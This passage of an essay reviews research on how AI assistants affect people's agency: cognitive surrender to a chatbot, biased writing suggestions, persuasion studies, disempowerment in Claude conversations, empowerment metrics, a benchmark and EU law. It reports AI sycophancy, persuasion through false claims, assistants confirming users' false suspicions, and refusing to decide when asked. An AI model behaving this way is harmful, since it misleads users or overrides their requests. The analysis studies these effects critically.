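In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied whether people notice when an AI system is wrong. They used questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting but incorrect answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

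In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked. For each question, hidden instructions randomly set the chatbot to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, even though they did not open it on nearly half the questions.

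When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes as uncritically accepting an AI system's answers instead of reasoning for oneself. The 80% figure overstates how often this happened. People who worked alone got more than half the questions wrong, so many of those who gave the chatbot's wrong answer might have given it anyway. The figure would also include anyone who checked the chatbot's explanation carefully but missed the mistake. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because the study randomised who had the chatbot and when it was wrong.

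The experiment measured people's confidence as well as their ability to resist a wrong answer. People with the chatbot were more confident even as their answers followed it, rating their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. Those who had faced more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. But Shaw and Nave did not ask whether people felt the answers were their own, so the experiment did not measure the sense of agency.

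Trusting the chatbot may have been reasonable if people had found chatbots reliable on similar questions before. A later online experiment with 450 people tested this by giving some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and telling them after each question whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Evidently they had been able to check the answers all along. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, even though the feedback could show them that the chatbot made mistakes, but with only seven questions they had little chance to learn how often it did. They received the money and the feedback together,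 so we can't tell which helped.

The chatbot was also useful. In another experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per question. Their accuracy was 33% on a question they had to answer alone. Those who used the chatbot at least twice got 71% right when it was correct, but only 12% when it was wrong. People who chose to use it may have differed from those who did not, but it seems to have let many people answer questions they could not have answered alone in the time. The higher scores do not show that their reasoning improved, since someone who copies "5 cents" may not know why it is right.

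None of these experiments tested whether people became worse at such questions afterwards, or whether they would have trusted an equally confident person as much. Shaw and Nave do cite work on endoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to an AI system can become worse at diagnosing without it. This loss of skill is a different problem from copying a wrong answer.

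People may resist an AI system's influence better when they have already given their own answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI system's answer, and could then change theirs. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their answer on about 33% of trials and kept it on the rest. When it agreed, they changed their answer on 0.3% of trials, so almost all the switches happened because the system had disagreed rather than because people had second thoughts.

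### Writing with a biased assistant

When an AI system helps someone write, its view is harder to separate from hers. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues report two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about controversial issues. Some used a program that suggested how to complete their sentences and favoured one side. A survey after the task found that their attitudes had moved towards that side. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of the bias.

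They also tended not to notice that their views had changed, according to Scientific American. Naaman told the magazine that his team had warned people about the bias before and after they wrote, "and nothing helped". In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), he said of a similar experiment that writing with such a program "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", but like expressing one's own thoughts with some help. If he is right about how it feels, people felt in control while the program shifted their opinions. But this is a researcher's description, and people can be unaware of a bias without feeling in control.

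The failed warnings are hard to interpret. If the suggestions contained good reasons, people were right to keep their new opinions after learning about the bias, just as a juror can be convinced by a barrister she knows is working for one side. But Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. If the arguments were equally good, something besides their quality must have made the difference. The researchers think people's attitudes changed because they had written the biased views themselves. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments were in a similar position when they defended faces they had not chosen.

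Korsgaard's test of disclosure would not detect this problem, since the suggestions still worked on people who knew about the bias. An influence can persist after disclosure because people have weighed it and found it sound, or because knowing about it doesn't help them resist. To find out which, researchers could give people strong and weak arguments against their new opinions. If good reasons had changed their minds, the strong arguments should change them back more often than the weak ones.

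### Advice that takes one's side

Suppose Mara tells her assistant about the quarrel with her brother, and it assures her that she did nothing wrong in breaking her promise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that such replies are common when they tested 11 AI models for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was at fault. Voters had blamed the poster in all 2,000, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

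The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered its users too readily, about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the other was not. After eight turns, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship.

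Both groups received advice, so these figures don't show how far flattery moved people from the view they would have held without any. No one established who was in the right in the real conflicts, so some of the people who became surer of themselves may have been correct. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person voters had blamed in a dispute. The effects were larger there, and people felt 62% more in the right after a sycophantic reply in one experiment and 43% more in the other. But these people had no real relationship at stake, and all three experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they apologised.

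In one of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, and this made no significant difference. An AI system had written all the replies, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label. The result suggests that a friend who flattered Mara in the same words would do as much harm. But real friends may flatter her less often, since the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did.

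Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. Participants still found the sycophantic replies more trustworthy and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice.

These experiments measured how much advice strengthens a view that someone already holds, but did not test whether they can still respond to reasons against it. To test that, Cheng and colleagues would have had to let the other person in the conflict reply and see whether a good reply changed the participant's mind. If Mara feels surer that she was right but would reconsider after listening to her brother, she still has the capacity to act for reasons, even though she was badly advised.

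### Persuasion by people and by AI systems

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI model that argued for the position, without being told which it was, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

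Compared with the control group, people who talked to a random member of the public moved 4.7 points towards the position. Those who talked to an elite competitive debater moved 8.3 points, and those who talked to an AI model moved about 13. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000.

The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They sent about 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. They also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, groups of persuaders that made more claims changed people's opinions more.

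Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible explanations for this pattern. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters most to a particular person, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data do not show which explanation is right. The answer matters for agency because people are responding to reasons in the first two cases, while in the third they are relying on the number of arguments, which is a poor guide to whether the conclusion is true.

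People were also bad at recognising false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied. False claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as true ones. The ability to weigh claims therefore gives people little protection if they cannot check them. These results don't show that people had stopped reasoning, since someone can reason well from a false claim.

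In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked people about the same issues again, and 2,782 answered. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from no effect. These declines are evidence against the fear that one such conversation permanently takes over someone's opinions. But people forget good reasons as well as bad ones, and the follow-up measured what people thought, not how well they could weigh arguments.

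The researchers also measured what people did, by letting them give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

The participants were paid volunteers exchanging messages with strangers, so a friend Mara trusts might persuade her more than any debater could. Even so, the comparison with human persuaders makes it harder to treat a changed opinion as lost agency. The debaters also changed people's minds by making factual claims in conversation, and few people would say this damaged anyone's capacity to decide.

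The same persuasive power can correct mistaken beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite findings that conversations with an AI system durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) and that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet (Luettgau and colleagues, 2026). But Costello and others reported in 2026 that AI models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Knowing how much a conversation changed someone's beliefs is therefore not enough to tell whether it left her better or worse informed.

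### Conversations outside the laboratory

Experiments can show what AI systems are able to do to people, but not how often it happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. The last two are close to a loss of autonomy. They distinguish disempowerment from a loss of capacity. For example, someone short of time might let Claude write a public comment that misstates her views, though she could have written her own.

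Since a conversation rarely reveals a person's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using Claude to rate the conversations. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, such as ones where Claude confirmed a user's suspicion that people were conspiring against him. Severe potential for the other kinds of disempowerment was rarer. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

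They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them. In 0.018%, users had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." This regret suggests that they could still compare what they had done with what they cared about. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

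In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs also got more approval, but those in which users had acted against their values got less. A company that trained its assistant on such ratings might therefore reward it for misleading people. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a program trained to score replies by how helpful, honest and harmless they were. When they used it to choose among Claude's replies to 360 invented prompts, the share that encouraged disempowerment neither rose nor fell much.

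These rates are rough. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so "mild" and "moderate" would count as agreement. The rates will also miss some harm, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. And without a comparison with human advisers, we can't tell whether Claude is worse than people's friends, who also draft messages for them and diagnose their partners as narcissists.

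The researchers found that harmful patterns became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, people were using them differently, or different people were giving ratings. They examined each conversation separately, so the trend does not show that anyone became less able to decide for themselves.

### Testing for a lost capacity

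Each of these studies leaves out something needed to show a loss of capacity. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with people and returned to their participants months later, but did not test how those participants responded to good counter-arguments. Shaw and Nave came closer to testing this, because their feedback gave people evidence of the chatbot's mistakes. People became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but the experiment ended after seven questions.

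A better experiment would randomly assign people to make decisions for several months with an AI assistant, with a human adviser, or alone. The researchers would then take away the help and give everyone new decisions to make. They would raise good and bad objections to whatever each person was inclined to do, and record which ones changed her mind.

People who weigh reasons well should change their minds more often for good objections than for bad ones. If this difference shrank among people who used the assistant, but not among those who had a human adviser or worked alone, the assistant would probably have damaged their ability to respond to reasons. Mara would do badly on this test after a year of reassurance from her assistant, but she might do well after a year with one that often changed her mind.

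## What protection each view would support

The company behind Mara's assistant could run this experiment on its users to find out whether good objections still change their minds. How it should respond to the results depends on what it owes those users. A view about what agency is can't settle that alone, but each view makes some protections easier to justify than others.

### What each view would ask of the company

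A realist thinks that Mara has a capacity to respond to reasons and that the company can damage it, so he would tell the company to check that each consideration its assistant lists influences people only as much as it supports taking the job. If reordering the list changes many users' decisions, the company should look for a layout where order matters less. Shea's idea that people have mechanisms for reconciling their beliefs suggests that the assistant should also point out when the start date in Mara's contract conflicts with what she believes, and let her resolve the conflict. Steward, who thinks that acting requires the power to refrain, could add that declining an offer should be as easy as accepting it.

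A follower of Dennett would protect the pattern that makes Mara's reasons a good guide to what she does. The company could try to predict users' decisions from what they said they wanted beforehand, and separately from how the assistant arranged its answer. If the arrangement became the better predictor, the assistant would be weakening the pattern. But predictability cannot be the whole aim, because an assistant that led Mara to care only about her salary would make her wants an excellent guide to her decisions. To object to that assistant, a follower of Dennett has to say that a rich pattern is worth more than a simple one, which Dennett's definition of a real pattern does not imply.

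A fictionalist would protect the practice of asking people for their reasons and holding them to their answers, and the facts that sustain it. The assistant could help Mara write to her brother, but it should ask her why she is going before drafting an explanation in her name. The company would also have to give the same account of her when it designs the assistant as when it answers her complaints.

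A sceptic who denies that Mara has agency can still protect her welfare and her freedom from other people's unchecked power. Such a sceptic would ask the company to find out how users are faring a year later, let outsiders inspect what it trains the assistant to achieve, and make it easy to switch to a rival. Sceptics about deserved blame, such as Pereboom, also have reason to reject the excuse, often made by companies, that a customer chose freely and must live with the result. If nobody deserves to suffer for a bad choice, the fact that Mara chose freely is a poor reason to let her suffer the consequences.

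The hidden fee would be objectionable on all four views. Disclosing it would give Mara a reason to discount the advice, bring her decision closer to what she wants, end a pretence, and expose the company to criticism. A regulator could therefore require disclosure without choosing between the views. But disclosure may not be enough, since warnings did not protect people from the biased writing assistant that Naaman's team studied. If Mara could not correct for the fee after learning about it, each view would support banning the fee.

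### A contented user

The views differ on what protection is needed when nothing has gone badly. Suppose Tomas has used an assistant since he was eighteen. It earns nothing from his choices, an independent body inspects it, and he could stop using it at any time. It has led him to his career, his city and most of his friends by selecting what to show him and when. Tomas is healthy and content, and says he would do it all again.

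The sceptic has little to object to. She might doubt that the freedom to leave is worth much to someone like Tomas if he has never considered leaving, but inspectors also protect him.

A follower of Dennett would ask whether Tomas's wants explain his choices. They do if the assistant found him a career that suited him, because he would have turned down one he disliked. If the assistant changed his wants first, his later choices still fit them, and the pattern in his behaviour may look as strong as anyone else's. Dennett's follower could then fault the assistant only by looking at how Tomas acquired his wants and whether he could still revise them.

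The fictionalist would listen to what Tomas says when a friend asks why he became a nurse. The practice is working if he gives reasons and defends them, but he has stopped taking part in it if he can only say that the assistant thought it best.

Realism alone does not give the realist a clear complaint, because people can keep a capacity they don't use. Someone who has not spoken Polish for years may still be able to speak it. If Tomas could weigh reasons perfectly well when the assistant was switched off, the assistant has left his capacity intact. To object, the realist has to add that people should govern their lives, not just be able to. Realism makes this easier to argue, because it implies that the assistant pre-empted a real decision-maker. But a realist could also think that Tomas has a good life and that nobody should disturb it.

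### Counting what a person can bring about

Engineers have tried to protect people's influence over their lives without settling any of this. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, the greatest amount of information that someone's actions could carry about her future situation. In symbols:

E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

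*A* is her action and *S* is the resulting state. *H(S)* is the uncertainty about that state, in bits, and *H(S | A)* is the uncertainty that remains once we know her action. The maximum is taken over every way she could choose her actions. If each action always leads to its own distinct outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes, so eight reachable outcomes give 3 bits and two give 1 bit.

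Uncertainty about the result of an action lowers empowerment. Suppose Mara can accept or decline, but a faulty form records the opposite of her answer one time in ten. Her empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. If the form recorded an answer at random, her empowerment would be zero, even though either result would still be possible.

The measure does not involve beliefs, desires or reasons, so a sceptic can use it as readily as a realist. An assistant can also use it without guessing what someone wants, but it therefore counts options whether or not that person values them.

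Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove how badly maximising empowerment can serve a person. In one example, an assistant can give her one of two control panels for three steps. The first has seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. She can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the second panel, she can reach any one of four goals she might have, at the first, second or third step, or reach none. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment gives her the first panel because it allows more histories, even though none of its switches are useful to her.

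A company could game the measure in the same way, by letting Mara customise every colour and sound in the app while the assistant quietly determined where she worked. Commitments also lower her empowerment on this measure, because a promise to her brother or a two-year contract closes off things she could otherwise have done. An assistant that maximised her empowerment might therefore advise her never to promise anything.

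Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people get what they are aiming for. If a form sent "decline" when Mara pressed "accept", and "accept" when she pressed "decline", her two actions would still lead to two distinct outcomes, so her empowerment would still be 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find the same weakness in a related measure, the amount an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. This measure is 0.9 bits both for an interface that gives people what they want 90% of the time and for one that never does.

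Heitzig and Potham had already proposed an alternative. Their measure starts with a list of goals and the probability that the person would attain each one if she pursued it. It raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and adds up the results, which favours reliable options. With a power of 2, one certain goal counts for 1, while two goals that each depend on a coin toss count for 0.5 together. The second panel scores higher on this measure because the person can reach all four goals with it and none with the switches. But somebody has to write the list, so they must still decide which goals are worthwhile, as with Mitelut and colleagues' separate evaluation of agency. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself.

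### When one person's options cost another's

Mara's move may widen her own options while narrowing those of her brother, who would have to look after their father alone. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of conflict in a simulation where a user, a bystander and an assistant share a small grid with boxes blocking some of the paths. The researchers trained the assistant to help the user, then measured how much the bystander's actions affected the state of the grid three steps later. They compared this with the same measure when the assistant acted at random.

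Across 400 random layouts, the bystander often lost influence, but how often depended on the assistant's powers and objective. The highest and lowest rates came from assistants with the same powers, which included freezing the bystander for three steps. The bystander lost influence in 96% of layouts when the assistant tried to infer and serve the user's goal, and in 27% when it maximised the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the first assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the second already allowed for them.

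They then tried an objective that gave the user's and the bystander's empowerment equal weight. In 106 layouts where the original objective had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Equal weighting is also a moral choice, and it is far from obvious that Mara's assistant should give her brother's options as much weight as hers. Using empowerment as a measure doesn't require settling what agency is, but it does require deciding whose influence counts.

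### Training an assistant to stop at the choices

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. They reasoned that the programmer has little influence over the result while she writes predictable code, so the assistant should write those parts and stop when she has a real choice to make.

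To train the assistant, researchers cut existing programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely the following text was. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. This training didn't require user ratings or guesses about what users were trying to build.

Eighteen programmers then tried the assistant and an untrained version that made suggestions of limited length, without knowing which was which. Most (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained one more. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they accepted. But the trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, which were about half as long on average, so the programmers may have preferred it because there was less to read. The study did not test whether they kept more control over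 their programs or became better programmers.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that similar assistants could take predictable actions for people in other tasks. This is riskier outside programming, where a step can be predictable because it matters to someone. For example, anyone who knew Mara well might predict that she would phone her brother before deciding, but an assistant that took over her predictable steps would send him a message instead.

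The version of empowerment used in both this assistant and the grid experiments makes the problem worse. It measures the influence of the actions people tend to take, rather than all the actions they could take, because this is easier to estimate. Someone who is certain to keep her promise therefore scores zero for keeping it, no matter how many other things she could have done.

### Scoring what assistants say

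*HumanAgencyBench* takes a different approach and looks for six behaviours that its creators think support agency. For each behaviour, a language model wrote a large number of requests from imaginary users, and the creators kept 500. A second model scored each assistant's reply, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. These are the averages for 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier:

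| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Going along with a user's unusual value, even if it costs her money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out an error that the user did not ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
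| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Newer models were not reliably better. Some Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

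A group of 468 people also rated 900 of the replies. The scoring model's ratings agreed with the average human rating better than individual people's ratings agreed with the average of everyone else's. This suggests the model is a reasonable substitute for a panel of raters, but also that people disagree considerably about which replies support agency.

The benchmark rates single replies and does not follow real users, so it cannot show that someone who uses a high-scoring assistant will weigh reasons better a year later. A company could also train its assistant to produce phrases that score well. *HumanAgencyBench* warns developers not to treat the scores as a target.

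### What the law assumes

The European Union's AI Act bans some ways of influencing people. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the text of Article 5(1)(a), which applies when all of the following are true:

- The AI system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or effect is "materially distorting the behaviour" of people by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
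- This causes them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken".
- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, somebody "significant harm".

The ban has applied since February 2025, the same month the European Commission published guidelines on it. The Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes them as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines treat a causal link as a separate condition and describe subliminal techniques as inherently covert. Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) adds that the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion". The guidelines associate persuasion with being open about one's aims and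 giving accurate information that people can assess for themselves.

A court might well find the hidden fee deceptive. It could also ask whether Mara would have accepted without the deception, much as List and Menzies would. But Mara is happier abroad, so the ban in Article 5(1)(a) would cover her case only if the assistant's methods were reasonably likely to cause her or someone else significant harm. It would not cover Tomas. The ban protects people's ability to decide only where losing it threatens their welfare, and a sceptic can support that.

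The phrase "ability to make an informed decision" comes closest to presupposing that agency is real, but a court can assess this ability without a theory of agency. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) describes a well-known model for assessing decision-making capacity by whether someone can express a choice, understand the facts, appreciate what they mean for her, and reason consistently. A doctor can test all of this by talking to a patient, whatever either of them thinks about free will.

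Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applications. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations and to override or stop it. They must also remain aware of "automation bias" (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya), the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

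Whichever view of agency is correct, Article 14 works in practice only if overseers respond differently to right and wrong outputs. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers even with rewards and feedback, so overseers who merely know about automation bias may not catch many mistakes.

Chile took a more physical approach with a 2021 constitutional amendment that requires the law to give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023, the Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The amended constitution remained in force after voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023. Even someone who thinks that beliefs and desires do not exist can support this protection, because it applies to brains and recordings of them. But it is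 hard to apply to Mara's case, because her assistant changed her brain activity only in the sense that any argument does, and a law against that would forbid teaching. To single out harmful changes, lawmakers would need something like the distinction between causing a decision in the right way and in the wrong way.

UNESCO's member states adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It recommends that governments protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, emphasizes explicit consent, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. The emphasis on consent assumes that people can agree to things, but people who hold any of the views on agency can distinguish an employee who agreed to wear a headset after learning what it records from one whose employer never told her.

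All of these texts can work even if agency is not real. The arguments behind them may depend on agency being real, since lawmakers often appeal to dignity and autonomy. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues observe that European regulations use the word "autonomy" often but without an agreed definition. The lack of a definition lets people with different views support the same rule, though they may disagree when a court has to decide a case like Tomas's.

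### Is protecting agency paternalistic?

Suppose Mara has thought about the offer for weeks. She is exhausted, the arguments seem evenly balanced, and she asks the assistant to decide for her. *HumanAgencyBench* would give the assistant a higher score for leaving the decision to her, even if she explains why she wants help. She could fairly call that refusal paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. She chose to have someone else break the tie, and the assistant overruled that choice to protect an idea of agency she may not share.

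The benchmark paper acknowledges that its choice of behaviours rests on value judgements, and that an experienced user may prefer a direct answer to a clarifying question. Its results also show a tension between supporting users' agency and doing what they ask. xAI's models scored lowest on deferring important decisions and maintaining social boundaries, the two behaviours that most require an assistant to resist a user's requests, but did well on the other four.

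The complaint does not apply to most of the protections in Mara's case, because they restrict the company. A ban on hidden fees takes away no option that Mara would want to keep, and neither does a requirement that the company let inspectors see what it trains its assistant to achieve.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is a useful guide to protections that do affect what users can have. Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, Mill thinks others should generally let him. Similarly, the assistant could ask Mara whether she has considered her father's health and tell her how unsure its prediction is. If she still wants a recommendation, it should give her one.

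Handing over a decision can also be a way of exercising agency. People do it when they hire a lawyer or let a friend choose the restaurant, and they would have less control over their lives if nobody would decide for them when asked. But they may gradually lose the ability to take the decision back. That risk supports limits on how companies design assistants, such as a ban on discouraging users from leaving, more than it supports refusing individual requests.

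Someone who understands all this and still wants to give up deciding for good is a harder case. Mill thought that nobody could freely sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abandon it. A realist who values the capacity to choose can make the same argument against permanent delegation, but only by overriding a choice that the person made with that capacity. The sceptic is even more open to the charge of paternalism. If welfare is what matters, she has no objection in principle to overruling Mara whenever this would benefit Mara. She can object only that people with such power tend to misjudge other people's interests or serve their own.

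Protecting autonomy can even seem to justify manipulation. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues cite the philosopher Robert Noggle, who describes cases where manipulating someone may improve her autonomy. A friend might trick a gambler into missing the last train to the casino, helping him live by the values he holds when he is calmer. A company could use the same argument to defend almost any influence it profits from. The friend's trick is easier to defend if the gambler had asked for help in advance and could withdraw the request. An assistant could likewise ask Mara which decisions she wants to make herself, and check occasionally whether she has changed her mind.
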